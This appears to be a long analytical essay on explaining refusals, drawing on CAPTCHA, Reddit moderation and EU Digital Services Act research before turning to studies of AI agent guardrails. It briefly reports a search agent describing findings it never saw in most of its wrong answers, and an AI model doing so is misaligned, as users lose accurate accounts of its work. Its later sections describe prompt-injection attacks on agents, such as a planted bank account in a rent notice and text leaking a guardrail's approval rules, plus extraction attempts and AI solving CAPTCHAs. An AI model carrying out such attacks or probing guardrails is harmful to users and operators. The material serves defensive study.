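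Some sites using reCAPTCHA version 2 also withheld the audio option from visitors whose connection looked suspicious. These visitors saw a message that their computer or network "may be sending automated queries" and that the service couldn't process the request. The message gave a reason for the refusal, but nothing a blind visitor could act on.

Better design can help users more than a better explanation. Bigham and Cavender (2009), in *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, put the playback controls in the answer box so that blind people could replay the audio without their screen reader talking over it, and their success rate rose by 59%.

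Studies of the general public also found that CAPTCHAs place a substantial burden on users. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), with 1,400 participants, confirmed earlier findings that many people abandon a task because of a CAPTCHA. According to *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024), people who failed on the first attempt often left the page. In *Dazed & Confused* (2023), Searles, Prapty and Tsudik followed more than 3,600 users of a university's account system for 13 months and concluded that reCAPTCHA version 2 should be retired.

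W3C welcomes background scores because they spare most people the puzzle, but it warns that a site may fall back on an inaccessible puzzle when a score is unclear. Hidden checks can also distort research without anyone noticing. Sites may block the automated browsers that researchers use to study the web, or send them different pages than other visitors get, so some results may describe only the sites that let the browsers in. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that 83% of 81 papers from leading venues didn't discuss the problem.

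### Does secrecy still keep AI out?

AI now solves many CAPTCHA puzzles. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that the best agents on one benchmark solved about 40% in 2025. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a different set of ten puzzle types, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but a puzzle alone is no longer much of a barrier to the best models.

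CAPTCHAs are considerably harder for AI agents when they also check how a visitor solves the puzzle. Song and colleagues repeated eight of the puzzle types and also checked whether the clicks and drags were consistent with a genuine attempt. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. These were general-purpose agents in a simulated setting, so the results don't show how well a program built to imitate human movements would do. A 45% success rate is also enough for an attacker who can retry.

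The evidence from real websites is mixed. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* found two tools that got past every defence it tested. But *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a Claude model powerful enough that Anthropic restricted access to it. The model spent so long trying to pick the odd shape out of a set of images that the challenge expired.

Attackers can also improve without any explanation. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a solver that trains on a larger model's answers and typically learns a new kind of puzzle after one or two encounters, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (2026). In a simulated year of monthly countermeasures, it recovered every time. Vaguer error messages wouldn't slow this solver, because it doesn't learn from them. Keeping scores secret probably still delays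 attackers for a while, but it protects websites best when they also limit attempts or ask for something a program can't easily supply.

### Giving the reason to someone else

Google gives website operators reasons that it doesn't give visitors. The same approach could work for AI refusals if whoever receives the reason is accountable and can act on it. If the administrator uses the assistant through an account that her employer manages, the AI company could show her a short refusal and tell the employer's security team what triggered it. The team knows whether she has permission to test the network, which the AI company can't easily check.

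The AI company would have to verify the employer first, since an intruder could set up his own company. Privacy is a harder problem, because an employee who asks an assistant how to report fraud by her boss wouldn't want him to receive the refusal and the reasons for it. The arrangement therefore suits narrow technical categories such as password testing much better than personal questions. It also does nothing for the many people who use a chatbot without going through an organization.

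### A second chance instead of a reason

A visitor with a middling score may never learn what looked suspicious, but she doesn't need to if she can type in a code from her phone. An earlier version of Cloudflare's *Error codes* similarly advised operators to let a possible bot retry and, after repeated failures, to verify the visitor another way. The second test, like a bank's request to authenticate a payment, works only if honest people can pass it more easily than attackers can.

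AI refusals often don't meet this condition. If the assistant only asks the administrator why she needs the password test, an intruder can invent an answer to the same question. A better test would ask for something only she can provide. Email authentication works partly because only someone who controls a domain can edit its public records. An AI company could ask her to add a code to her company's public domain records before the assistant writes the script. That wouldn't prove she owns every device on the network, but it would be much harder to fake than a claim of permission.

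Such a test takes effort, so it makes more sense for someone who often needs restricted help than for someone with a single question. It also needs an accessible alternative, or it will repeat the mistake of the audio CAPTCHA. It can't replace a reason when no proof would change the answer. Someone who asks for help making a pathogen more dangerous shouldn't get a second chance, and the refusal shouldn't suggest one.

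## What happens when platforms explain why they removed a post?

Online communities also deal with both honest people and deliberate rule-breakers, and some moderators explain why they removed a post. Public forums keep a record of posts, so researchers can see what people do in the months after a removal. People who got a reason generally had fewer posts removed later. It is less clear whether the reason caused this, or whether everyone who avoided another removal had started following the rules.

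Most of the research concerns Reddit, which has more than a million communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. In 2019, when the main studies appeared, Reddit did not automatically tell authors that a moderator had removed their post. The moderator could reply under the post, send a private message, attach a short label or say nothing. As a result, some removals were explained, some were unexplained, and some the author never heard about.

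### Explanations and later removals

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

Later research found similar results. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu of about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. After a removal, users tended to break the rules less often and their posts received more upvotes, Reddit's measure of community approval. Both changes were larger when users had received an explanation or guidelines.

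Neither study assigned explanations at random, and moderators may prefer to explain removals to people who seem sincere. Suppose, hypothetically, that without any explanation, 20% of newcomers who misread a rule and 80% of spammers would have another post removed. If moderators write only to the newcomers, users who received an explanation will have a repeat removal rate of 20%, compared with 80% for the others, even if nobody reads the explanations. Researchers can adjust for a user's history, but it is much harder to adjust for whatever made a moderator think someone was worth writing to.

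*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) reports that users who received explanations also posted less afterwards. Posting less gave them fewer chances to break a rule, which could account for part of the drop in removals.

### What the authors of removed posts thought

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, contacted Reddit users within hours of their posts being removed and analysed 907 replies. About 40% of respondents said they had received an explanation. Those respondents were more likely than the others to consider the removal fair (regression coefficient 0.384) and slightly more likely to expect to post there again (0.088).

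Among people who received an explanation, those who learned something new from it thought the removal was fairer. Posting the explanation as a public comment rather than sending it as a private message made no detectable difference, and neither did people's belief about whether a bot had written it. This suggests that an automated explanation can work about as well as a human one if it tells the user something new.

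People who had read a community's rules before posting were less likely to think the removal was fair. Some had tried to follow the rules and still had their posts removed, while others found the rules vague or hard to follow. A notice that only points to the rules is unlikely to help these people. If the network administrator has read an AI company's usage policy and believes it allows her password test, a refusal that cites the policy won't tell her where she went wrong.

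Only 8.2% of the people contacted completed the survey, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The survey also couldn't show whether explanations caused people to see removals as fair, since communities that explain their removals may also treat people better in other ways.

### People who see someone else's explanation

Reddit moderators often explain a removal publicly, under the removed post. In their bystander study, Jhaver and colleagues took users who had commented in threads with these explanations on two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science, in June 2022. They matched these bystanders with similar users who hadn't commented in any thread containing an explanation, and compared the two groups over the following six months.

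The bystanders became more active, and a larger share of their activity was replies to others. But the share of their posts that moderators removed did not change significantly. Reading why someone else's post broke a rule doesn't seem to have made people much better at following the rules in general, although they may have learned to avoid that particular mistake.

Even the increase in activity may have another cause. The researchers couldn't see who had read an explanation, so they counted everyone who commented in the thread, including people who might have left before the explanation appeared. People who join a large discussion might also have become more active without an explanation.

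Other users usually don't see an AI's refusals, because the conversations are private. An AI company that wants other honest users to benefit from them would have to publish examples of refused requests and acceptable alternatives, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec.

### Experiments

The strongest evidence about cause comes from an experiment on guidance that people saw before posting. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) tested a Reddit feature that checks a draft against a community's rules and can show the author a message or prevent submission. The experiment followed 97,616 people in 33 subreddits for 63 days, with these effects on removals:

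| Who removed the posts | Change with guidance |
|---|---|
| Reddit's automatic moderation tool | 34.9% fewer removals |
| Reddit's administrators | 9.2% fewer, which could be due to chance given the number of tests |
| The community's moderators | No significant change |

Specific advice therefore helped people write posts that passed the automatic checks. But among people who submitted a post, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those who had seen the guidance. The advice may have helped some people pass the automatic checks without meeting the moderators' standards. Moderators may also have had more bad posts to remove because the automatic tool was no longer catching them first.

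The same could happen if an AI's refusal explains how to pass a check that relies on a proxy, so some requests that pass would still need a second review. People also saw the guidance while they were writing, so the result doesn't show how they would react to a reason given after a platform removed their finished post.

Other experiments tested removing or filtering content rather than explaining removals. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filtering changed how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved. On Twitter, randomly reporting hateful posts made the company more likely to remove them, but the people who posted them were no less likely to post hate again. Removing or hiding content may therefore protect other people without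 changing the behaviour of the person who posted it.

Studies in which removal improved behavior often combined it with something else. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) discusses research on Facebook and Reddit which found that people whose harmful posts were removed broke the rules less often later. In both cases users also received information about appeals and future penalties, and the Reddit users learned why their content had been removed, so any of these could have led to the improvement. None of these experiments randomly gave some people a reason after a removal and withheld it from others, which would be the best way to test whether the reason itself helps.

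### Following the rules or avoiding detection?

A fall in removals would be hard to interpret even in a perfect experiment. A user who had three posts removed last month and none this month may have stopped breaking the rules or may have learned to disguise what he posts, and the moderators' records would look the same either way.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, say it remains unclear which of these explains the earlier results. They examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, and estimated how likely each user was to comply afterwards:

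compliance = (1 − probability of withdrawing) × (1 − probability of resisting)

Users count as withdrawing if they post far less than before, and as resisting if moderators keep having to act against them. A spammer who stays active and learns to avoid detection would therefore count as highly compliant, while one who abandons his account and opens another would count as having withdrawn, though he is still sending spam.

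By this measure, people complied most after a message from a bot. They were most likely to withdraw after a message from a moderation team's shared account. Longer explanations were linked to less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. This last result is tentative, because only 33 of the 480 combinations tested remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The study compared explained removals only with one another, so it can't show whether explaining was better than saying nothing.

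The samples included some determined rule-breakers. In the 2019 survey, a few respondents called themselves trolls. One described his post as "disgusting" and had hoped for funny reactions before moderators removed it. Another kept posting in a community for supporters of an American football team because he hated the team. These people would have learned nothing from a clearer explanation, since they already knew they were breaking the rules.

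But trolls seem to have been a minority. About 73% of respondents had not suspected that moderators would remove their post, and only 13% had. Trolls may have been less willing to answer the survey, or less honest when they did. Still, the average benefit of explanations on Reddit probably comes mostly from people who had made a mistake, and is weak evidence of how a committed attacker would use the same information.

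Jhaver and colleagues warn that explanations may give users clues for avoiding moderation, particularly when an automatic tool looks for keywords. They cite earlier research on Instagram, where communities promoting eating disorders used variant spellings to get around hashtag restrictions. Telling a user which word triggered an AI's filter would carry the same risk.

### From voluntary principles to a legal duty

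In 2018, human rights organizations, advocates and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, voluntary standards that ask platforms to tell users which rule a removed post broke and how to appeal. A 2021 revision allows exceptions for things like spam, phishing and malware, but asks companies to state those exceptions in their rules.

The EU's Digital Services Act made a similar duty binding. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store users' information, to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict a post or an account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. The duty covers removing or demoting posts, suspending payments and closing accounts.

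Suppose the network administrator posts her password-testing script on a European security forum, and the forum removes it. The statement would have to cover these points:

| What Article 17 requires | What the forum might write |
|---|---|
| The restriction, and where relevant its territory and duration | "We have permanently removed your post in all countries." |
| The facts behind the decision | "It contains a script that tries default passwords on every device it finds." |
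| Any use of automation | "An automatic filter flagged it and a moderator confirmed the decision." |
| The law or rule, and why it applies | "Our rules forbid tools that can break into devices without the owner's permission." |
| How to object | "You can appeal through our complaints page." |

This is much more than most AI refusals contain. It gives the ground for the decision, what triggered it, and a way to challenge it, but not the filter's score or the signals it uses. The Act requires a statement to be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, which leaves a platform some room to withhold details that would mainly help people evade detection.

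### Why spammers get no reason

Article 17 does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the Act's preamble describes as content spread by intentionally manipulating a service, for example with bots or fake accounts. Platforms do not have to explain these removals because the law presumes that the recipient is an adversary. A spammer who received a precise explanation for each of 10,000 deleted messages could use them to work out what the filter catches, and he has little honest reason to appeal.

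The exemption covers only content that is deceptive, high-volume and commercial. A person who posts one illegal threat is still entitled to a statement of reasons, and so is someone who repeatedly posts political abuse from his own account. Under the law, a platform can't withhold its reasons just because the content is dangerous or it suspects the user of bad intentions.

An AI company could use a similar test. If an account sends thousands of slightly altered versions of a refused request, that is good evidence that someone is probing the filter, and the company could stop giving that account reasons for its refusals. A single question about a sensitive subject such as password testing would not be enough. The test would miss attackers who spread their attempts over many accounts, but it would rarely deprive an honest user of an explanation.

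The platform decides whether content falls within the exemption, so a business it mistakes for a spammer won't get the statement that would have revealed the mistake.

### What platforms actually tell people

Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that platforms only partly followed the database's intended structure and that many records were inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies.

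The database is more useful for comparing platforms than for checking individual decisions. It shows how often a platform cites a particular rule or uses automation, but it doesn't contain the removed posts. A reader therefore can't tell whether the stated reason fits the post, let alone whether it was the real cause of the removal.

The notice a user receives can be just as uninformative, so a company can send billions of notices without helping users correct a mistake. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok told people only, "This content was removed because of a Community Guidelines violation." They could click a button to appeal but didn't know what would happen next.

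Enforcement has dealt partly with appeals. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram's appeals did not appear to let users explain their side or supply evidence. Even a precise reason is of little use if the user can't respond to it. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for other failings involving its paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data.

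### Secretly reduced visibility

A platform can also leave a post up and show it to fewer people without telling the author, which users call shadowbanning. The Digital Services Act requires the platform to give a statement of reasons for this restriction. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied the rule to X in a case brought by Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher.

X restricted Mekić's account after he posted about a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material, which made him harder to find through search. The court ruled that X had broken Article 17 by failing to give him a proper explanation. In a separate ruling under the GDPR, it ordered X to provide information about the automated decision. Secrecy does the most harm to users like Mekić, who discuss a sensitive subject and have no reason to expect an automated system to flag them as offenders.

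The main argument for secrecy is that it wastes a spammer's time. If a platform openly closes his account, he may open another within minutes, but if it hides his posts without telling him, he may keep posting to nobody for days, and the platform can learn more about his methods. The tactic works best when new accounts are easy to open and the spammer doesn't check whether his posts are reaching anyone.

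A professional spammer can check whether his posts are visible, though. If he has a program look for each post from a second account, hiding the removal delays him by only a few minutes. Ordinary users are much less likely to check. In the survey by Jhaver and colleagues, 41.8% of respondents hadn't noticed that their post was gone until the researchers contacted them. Some might have noticed later, but honest people can easily miss a hidden restriction.

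People can't appeal a removal they don't know about. When they do find out, they may imagine a worse reason than the real one. Some respondents whose political posts had disappeared without notice concluded that the moderators were biased against them. Respondents who had noticed the removal themselves or heard about it from a moderator were more likely to consider it fair than those who hadn't known.

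Unless the spam exemption or another exception applies, Article 17 requires a platform to explain a restriction no later than the date it begins. The platform therefore can't get the benefits of both approaches by hiding the restriction for a day and then explaining it. Under the Act, platforms can keep restrictions secret from spammers but must explain them to nearly everyone else. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided platforms don't stretch the definition of spam.

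### Does the duty cover a chatbot's refusal?

ChatGPT now falls under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules, but this probably doesn't give users a right to reasons for its refusals. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Services qualify if they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and users' well-being.

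Article 17 applies to hosting services, and being designated a search engine doesn't make ChatGPT a hosting service. The article also concerns restrictions on information the user provided. When ChatGPT declines to write the administrator's script, it withholds something she asked for but doesn't remove or demote anything she provided.

In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, but Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may still have to include it in its risk assessment as a "related system". Regulators could then ask whether mistaken refusals keep people from lawful information, but their review would cover the whole system and wouldn't entitle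 each refused user to an explanation.

Some parts of a chatbot service look more like hosting. If the administrator built a custom chatbot for checking office networks and published it through ChatGPT, OpenAI would be storing information she provided and showing it to others. She would have a much stronger claim to a statement of reasons if OpenAI took the chatbot down than if ChatGPT had refused to help her write it.

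## What happens when attackers read an AI agent's refusals?

The Reddit studies provide little evidence about what a determined attacker would do with a reason. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with AI agents that call tools such as a payment system or a calendar. In the test, a guardrail that blocks unsafe tool calls faced an attacker that read every refusal. When the guardrail followed sensible hand-written rules, explaining its refusals helped the attacker more than the honest user. After training against such an attacker, the guardrail could explain its refusals with almost no extra risk.

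### A blocked rent payment

In the main version of the experiment, an honest user gives an agent a task, and the attacker tries to make the agent do something else. The attacker can alter the user's message and tool results before the agent sees them. The guardrail checks every tool call before it runs and every reply before the user gets it. When it blocks something, the agent, the user and the attacker can all read its message, but the attacker can't see its rules or private notes. The guardrail also has a copy of the user's original request, which the attacker can't change.

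Suppose a user asks her agent to read a notice from her landlord and adjust her rent payment. The notice raises the rent from €1,100 to €1,200, but the attacker has added a line giving a different bank account. The agent tries to change both the amount and the account, and the guardrail blocks the call. Man and colleagues compare three messages it could send:

| The message | What the agent does | What the attacker gains |
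|---|---|---|
| Silent: "This request can't be completed as-is." | Abandons the rent change | Only the knowledge that the call failed |
| Rule-revealing: a new recipient must appear in two transaction records, and this one appears only in the notice | Looks for a second record | A condition that a fake record would meet |
| Request-grounded: the last rent payment was transaction 7, and the request covers its amount but not its recipient | Changes only the amount | No condition that a false claim would meet |

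The two-record rule is a proxy criterion, since a fake record satisfies it while the money still goes to the thief. The request-grounded message gives the agent more practical help without revealing how the guardrail detected the problem. The message compares the blocked call with the user's request, which the attacker can't change.

Man and colleagues ran this scenario five times with a fixed message and five times with their trained guardrail. The agent made the rent change in none of the runs with the fixed message and in four of the five with the trained guardrail. In one of those four, the attacker's false details led the agent to try to change the user's Spotify subscription, and the guardrail's message identified which payment was the rent. The attacker could read that message too, but the agent had already listed both payments where the attacker could see them. Man and colleagues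 picked this scenario to illustrate recovery, so it doesn't show how often messages help.

### Learning rules from attacks

The guardrail and the attacker are both language models. Training changes a library of written rules that each one uses, and leaves their weights fixed. The guardrail has decision rules, which cover what to block, and message rules, which cover what to say and what to leave out. It has to decide whether to block before it writes the message, so that the message rules don't affect the decision.

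The training material was 65 pairs of tasks. Each pair put an honest goal and a harmful goal in the same simulated world with the same tools. If both goals involve changing a scheduled payment, the guardrail has to identify which change the user authorized, because it can't do well by blocking or approving every payment change.

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The attacker made up to five attempts at the harmful goal, reading every message and using what it had learned from earlier attempts.
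2. A program checked the simulated world to see what had actually happened, such as whether a payment had changed, and ignored what the agent said it had done.
3. Another model looked for lessons. If an attack succeeded after a refusal, the decision was too lax or the message revealed too much. If the honest task succeeded after a refusal, the message was useful.
4. A model then revised one side's rules, alternating between the attacker and the guardrail.

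The attacker learned only from what a real attacker could see, while the guardrail's revisions drew on the full record.

A rule that stops the newest attacker may reopen a gap that an older one used, so Man and colleagues kept every earlier version. Let *M*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the share of harmful goals that attacker version *i* achieves against guardrail version *j*. They chose a mixture *x* of attackers that solves

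max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*y*</sub> *x*<sup>T</sup>*My*

where *y* is a mixture of guardrail versions. This is the mix of old and new attackers that does best when the guardrail side chooses its best reply. Since *M* measures only attacks, they also scored each guardrail on honest tasks with no attacker present. Otherwise, a guardrail that blocked everything would have looked perfect.

One of the learned message rules covers confidential lists, such as a company's approved payment destinations. A refusal may disclose that the requested destination isn't approved, but it must not name, count or describe the approved ones, or comment on other candidates, because an attacker could reconstruct the list from a series of denials. OpenAI has the same worry about users who guess at secret instructions, but this rule protects the list without lying. An attacker can still test destinations by attempting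 a payment to each, but unexplained refusals would reveal just as much.

### What explanations cost

Man and colleagues tested the finished guardrail on 474 scenarios adapted from published benchmarks, with a different model as the attacker. Each scenario got five attempts, and a goal counted as achieved if any attempt achieved it. These are the results with the same agent and guardrail models as in training:

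| Guardrail | Attack success | Honest tasks completed under attack | Honest tasks completed with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed message, nothing learned | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Learned decisions and messages | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

The hand-written rules already required the guardrail to describe a problem that others could check, not to reveal how it detects attacks, and never to suggest a step that an attacker could satisfy just by claiming something. Even with these precautions, the explanations raised attack success by 9 points and honest completion under attack by only 1.5. With 474 scenarios, chance is unlikely to explain the 9-point increase but could easily explain the 1.5-point one. A developer who only instructs a model to explain itself safely may therefore take on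 much of the risk of explanations for little of the benefit.

The increase may not come entirely from attackers reading the explanations. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark in which the attacks never respond to messages, hand-written explanations also raised attack success, from 1.2% to 2.7%. Perhaps asking for an explanation changed some of the guardrail's decisions, or the explanations helped a misled agent retry a harmful call.

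The trained guardrail allowed nearly the same share of attacks as the silent one, and with it honest users completed 9.8 points more of their tasks under attack. But it had also learned to make better decisions, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from its messages. Honest users still completed fewer tasks than they would have with no guardrail.

The percentages also depend on allowing five attempts. If every scenario were equally hard, 31% over five attempts would mean about 7% per attempt. Repeated attempts raise the honest completion rate in the same way, and a real user may not try five times.

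In another version of the training, the attacker saw a fixed sentence instead of each message. The resulting guardrail let 39.5% of attacks succeed, about the same as the hand-written rules. Training apparently made the explanations safer only when the attacker could read them.

### A stronger guardrail model

The clearest evidence about messages comes from a separate test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the guardrail and used the same learned rules:

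| Guardrail | Attack success | Honest tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message, nothing learned | 22.8% | 64.0% |
| Learned decisions, fixed message | 22.6% | 60.1% |
| Learned decisions, learned messages | 22.1% | 86.1% |

The guardrails in the last two rows use the same decision rules, so the 26-point gain in honest completion should come from the messages. Attack success did not rise. Better decisions alone didn't help honest users, probably because the agent didn't know what to fix after a block. With the learned messages, the agent completed more tasks than it did without a guardrail (73.8%), so the messages seem to have brought it back to the user's task after the attacker had distracted it. It also needed about a quarter fewer tool calls per completed task.

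Man and colleagues didn't test hand-written explanations with this stronger guardrail. A more capable model might follow careful instructions better, so it's unclear how much of the improvement requires training.

The study also shows that a test can miss a lot if its attacks never adapt. With no guardrail, attacks on a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent succeeded in 0.1% of cases in the older AgentDojo test and 66.3% of the new scenarios. Besides adapting, the new attacker could alter the user's message and had five attempts, so adaptation explains only part of the gap. Still, a developer who relied on AgentDojo would have thought this agent hardly needed protection.

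### What the experiment leaves open

Man and colleagues trained each version only once because training was expensive, which makes the finding that training solves the problem less certain. The test with the stronger guardrail isn't an independent repeat, because it used the same set of learned rules. The lack of repeated training runs doesn't affect the finding that hand-written explanations helped attackers, because neither guardrail in that comparison was trained.

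The same model played the attacker in all the new scenarios. It adapted within each attempt, but it didn't spend weeks searching for weaknesses in the finished guardrail, as a well-funded attacker might. In training, each new attacker still made small gains against the current guardrail, so one with more time would probably make more.

The good results also depend on keeping attackers from changing the stored copy of the user's request. If an attacker could alter that copy, the request-grounded message about the rent would identify the wrong account as the correct one.

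### Feedback when the attacker isn't reading

Two other recent guardrails give agents reasons, and the study of each found that the reasons helped agents recover. But neither study tested the reasons on an attacker that adapted to them.

In Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, a model answers five set questions about each tool call, such as whether the user's request justifies the details of the call. A fixed list of rules then turns the answers into a decision. The researchers tested three kinds of feedback on 70 cases:

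| Feedback after a denial | Honest tasks completed, all cases | Honest tasks completed after a denial | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition that failed | 60.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 34.9% | 2.9% |

Detailed feedback looks useful, though the best and worst rows differ by only seven tasks in the first column. The absence of successful attacks is little evidence about the effects of disclosure, because the attacks came from five fixed templates and couldn't adapt to the reasons given. The agent's model also resisted these attacks well without a guardrail, with only 2.85% succeeding in the full set of tests.

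In another test, closer to this question, Ma and colleagues gave the guardrail 95 harmful calls along with planted text. They used the text to disclose the guardrail's questions and its rule for approval, and to press for answers that would satisfy the rule. None of the calls got through. They prepared the text in advance and didn't revise it after failures, but the result suggests that attackers can know a rule without being able to meet it.

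In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote a guardrail's rules in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. After a denial, the guardrail can return the rule the agent broke and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. In customer-service tasks with five open models, this feedback raised the share of denied actions that were recovered from 5.5% (34 of 620) to 9.1% (48 of 526). It also cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated fewer of them. The rules forbid many of the denied actions outright, so no explanation could have led to a recovery in those cases.

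The customer-service tasks had simulated customers but no attacker. Sankar and colleagues also ran a large attack benchmark, in which their guardrail cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. The guardrail gave feedback throughout that test, with no silent version for comparison, so the results don't show whether the feedback helped any attacks succeed.

### Are reasons safer when a fixed rule decides?

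Attackers can't argue their way past a fixed rule, as they may with a model's own reason for refusing. In LeanGuard, some purchases can be exchanged only after the customer confirms that exact exchange on a trusted screen, and each confirmation works once. If a document says that the customer has already agreed, the guardrail ignores that claim. It can therefore ask for confirmation openly, much as a bank asks a customer to authenticate a payment.

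Revealing even a fixed rule can help an attacker, though. If a thief learns that a new recipient must appear in two transaction records, he can fake a record. The source of the evidence matters more than whether a rule or a model makes the decision. Suppose the network administrator's company lets an agent run her password test only on devices in its own equipment register. An intruder who learns this still has to get into the register, but if the guardrail accepted a list typed into the chat, he would only have to type one.

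Attackers can also influence some systems with fixed rules, because a model supplies the facts that the rules use. In the test with 95 harmful calls, the planted text changed the answer MetaPermit's model gave about risk in 16.8% of cases, though its other answers still blocked every call. With a smaller model supplying the answers, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of all cases and 5.8% of banking cases. When Ma and colleagues submitted 50 queries 20 times each, only 42% got the same decision every time, so a repeated attempt might also succeed by luck.

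A model can also explain its decisions safely in some settings. The trained guardrail in *FORK* is a model, and sending its messages was hardly more dangerous than sending none. In one published case, the attacker tried to get the agent to add a calendar entry, and the guardrail replied that the user had asked only for travel information. The attacker then repeated the instruction as if it came from the user. The guardrail refused again because the protected copy of the user's request hadn't changed.

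Explaining a refusal should therefore be least risky when the decision depends on something the attacker can't fake or argue away. None of the three studies tested this by giving the same adaptive attacker the same explanations while varying whether a fixed rule or a persuadable model made the decision.

### Refusals that quote what they protect

A refusal can also reveal the information it is meant to protect. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested nine model configurations on trade documents containing details they had been told to withhold, such as the names of the companies involved. In 895 attempts to extract these details, 52 answers revealed one. In 27 of these, the model declined but quoted the protected value while doing so, like a person who says, "I can't tell you that the buyer is Harbour Foods." A test that counted refusals would have scored those 27 answers as successes.

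Lee and Lee also tried removing the protected fields before the document reached the model. None of 219 extraction attempts succeeded, compared with 56 of 219 when the model had the fields and an instruction not to reveal them. One small open model accounted for 47 of those 56. The models completed 219 of 220 ordinary tasks either way. But the method protected only labelled fields. When the same information also appeared elsewhere, such as in free text, it still reached the model in all seven cases where the researchers could detect it.

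This matters for explained refusals because the model that writes the reason often has access to information it should not reveal. The guardrail in *FORK* can see confidential facts while it writes a private note for the operator and a public message in one step, and it relies on instructions to keep the two apart. A developer could reduce the risk by having a separate model write the message from approved facts only, or by checking each message for protected values before sending it. A fixed sentence avoids this risk, which is a modest reason to prefer bare refusals when the secret is valuable.

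### When the agent can't use the reason

How much a reason helps depends on whether the agent can act on it. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026) recorded 14,008 refused tool calls, mostly refused over format or missing evidence rather than safety. In one case, a small model supplied every necessary value but put three under the wrong labels. The software listed the three missing fields, but the model sent the same mislabeled values four times.

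Another refusal included an instruction to remove information that a related tool required. The developers corrected that message and made the software accept some obvious mislabelling. After these and other changes, six models each succeeded in 6 to 21 more runs out of about 30. The researchers had picked models that were doing badly, so some improvement was likely anyway. Still, fixing an overly strict check can help more than explaining it.

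Even an accurate error message may not stop an agent from repeating a failed call. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models became more likely to write a failed call again once the call and its error message were in the conversation. They reproduced it exactly on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the failed call being in the conversation, and the wording of the error made little difference.

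The wording of a refusal affects how some agents respond. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents a search tool that refused when it had no supporting documents. Two agents correctly declined to answer 83.7% of the time after a refusal with an explanation and 79.5% after one without, and a direct instruction worked better than either. A third agent almost never declined. It kept searching, and in 72% of its wrong answers it described a finding it had never seen.

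None of these studies involved an attacker. They suggest a safety refusal will help a weak agent most if it gives a concrete next step, as the rent message did by naming the right payment. If the refusal gives only a general reason, the agent may keep repeating the blocked call.

### From agents to chat

The results on agents carry over to chat only in part, because a chatbot often can't separate the attacker from the user. Man and colleagues also tested 203 scenarios in which the user was the attacker, so the guardrail had no honest request to compare with. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, attacks succeeded in 23.5% to 34.6% of these scenarios, depending on the agent, compared with 6.3% to 22.1% when the user was honest. The scenarios differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the idea that much of the defense comes from the protected request. The study compared silent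 and explained refusals only when the user was honest, so it doesn't show whether the learned messages would be safe in an ordinary chat with an attacker.

Actions are also easier to check than answers. A guardrail can compare the recipient of a payment with the user's request, but there is no equally definite test of whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous. In all 289 of LeanGuard's tests where the attack still succeeded, the guardrail had approved no call that changed data. The harm was in the text the agent wrote, and many chatbots produce only text.

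The warning about hand-written rules probably applies to chat, where attackers read refusals too. The effect there could be much larger or smaller, since the 9-point increase comes from one agent, one guardrail model and one attacker.

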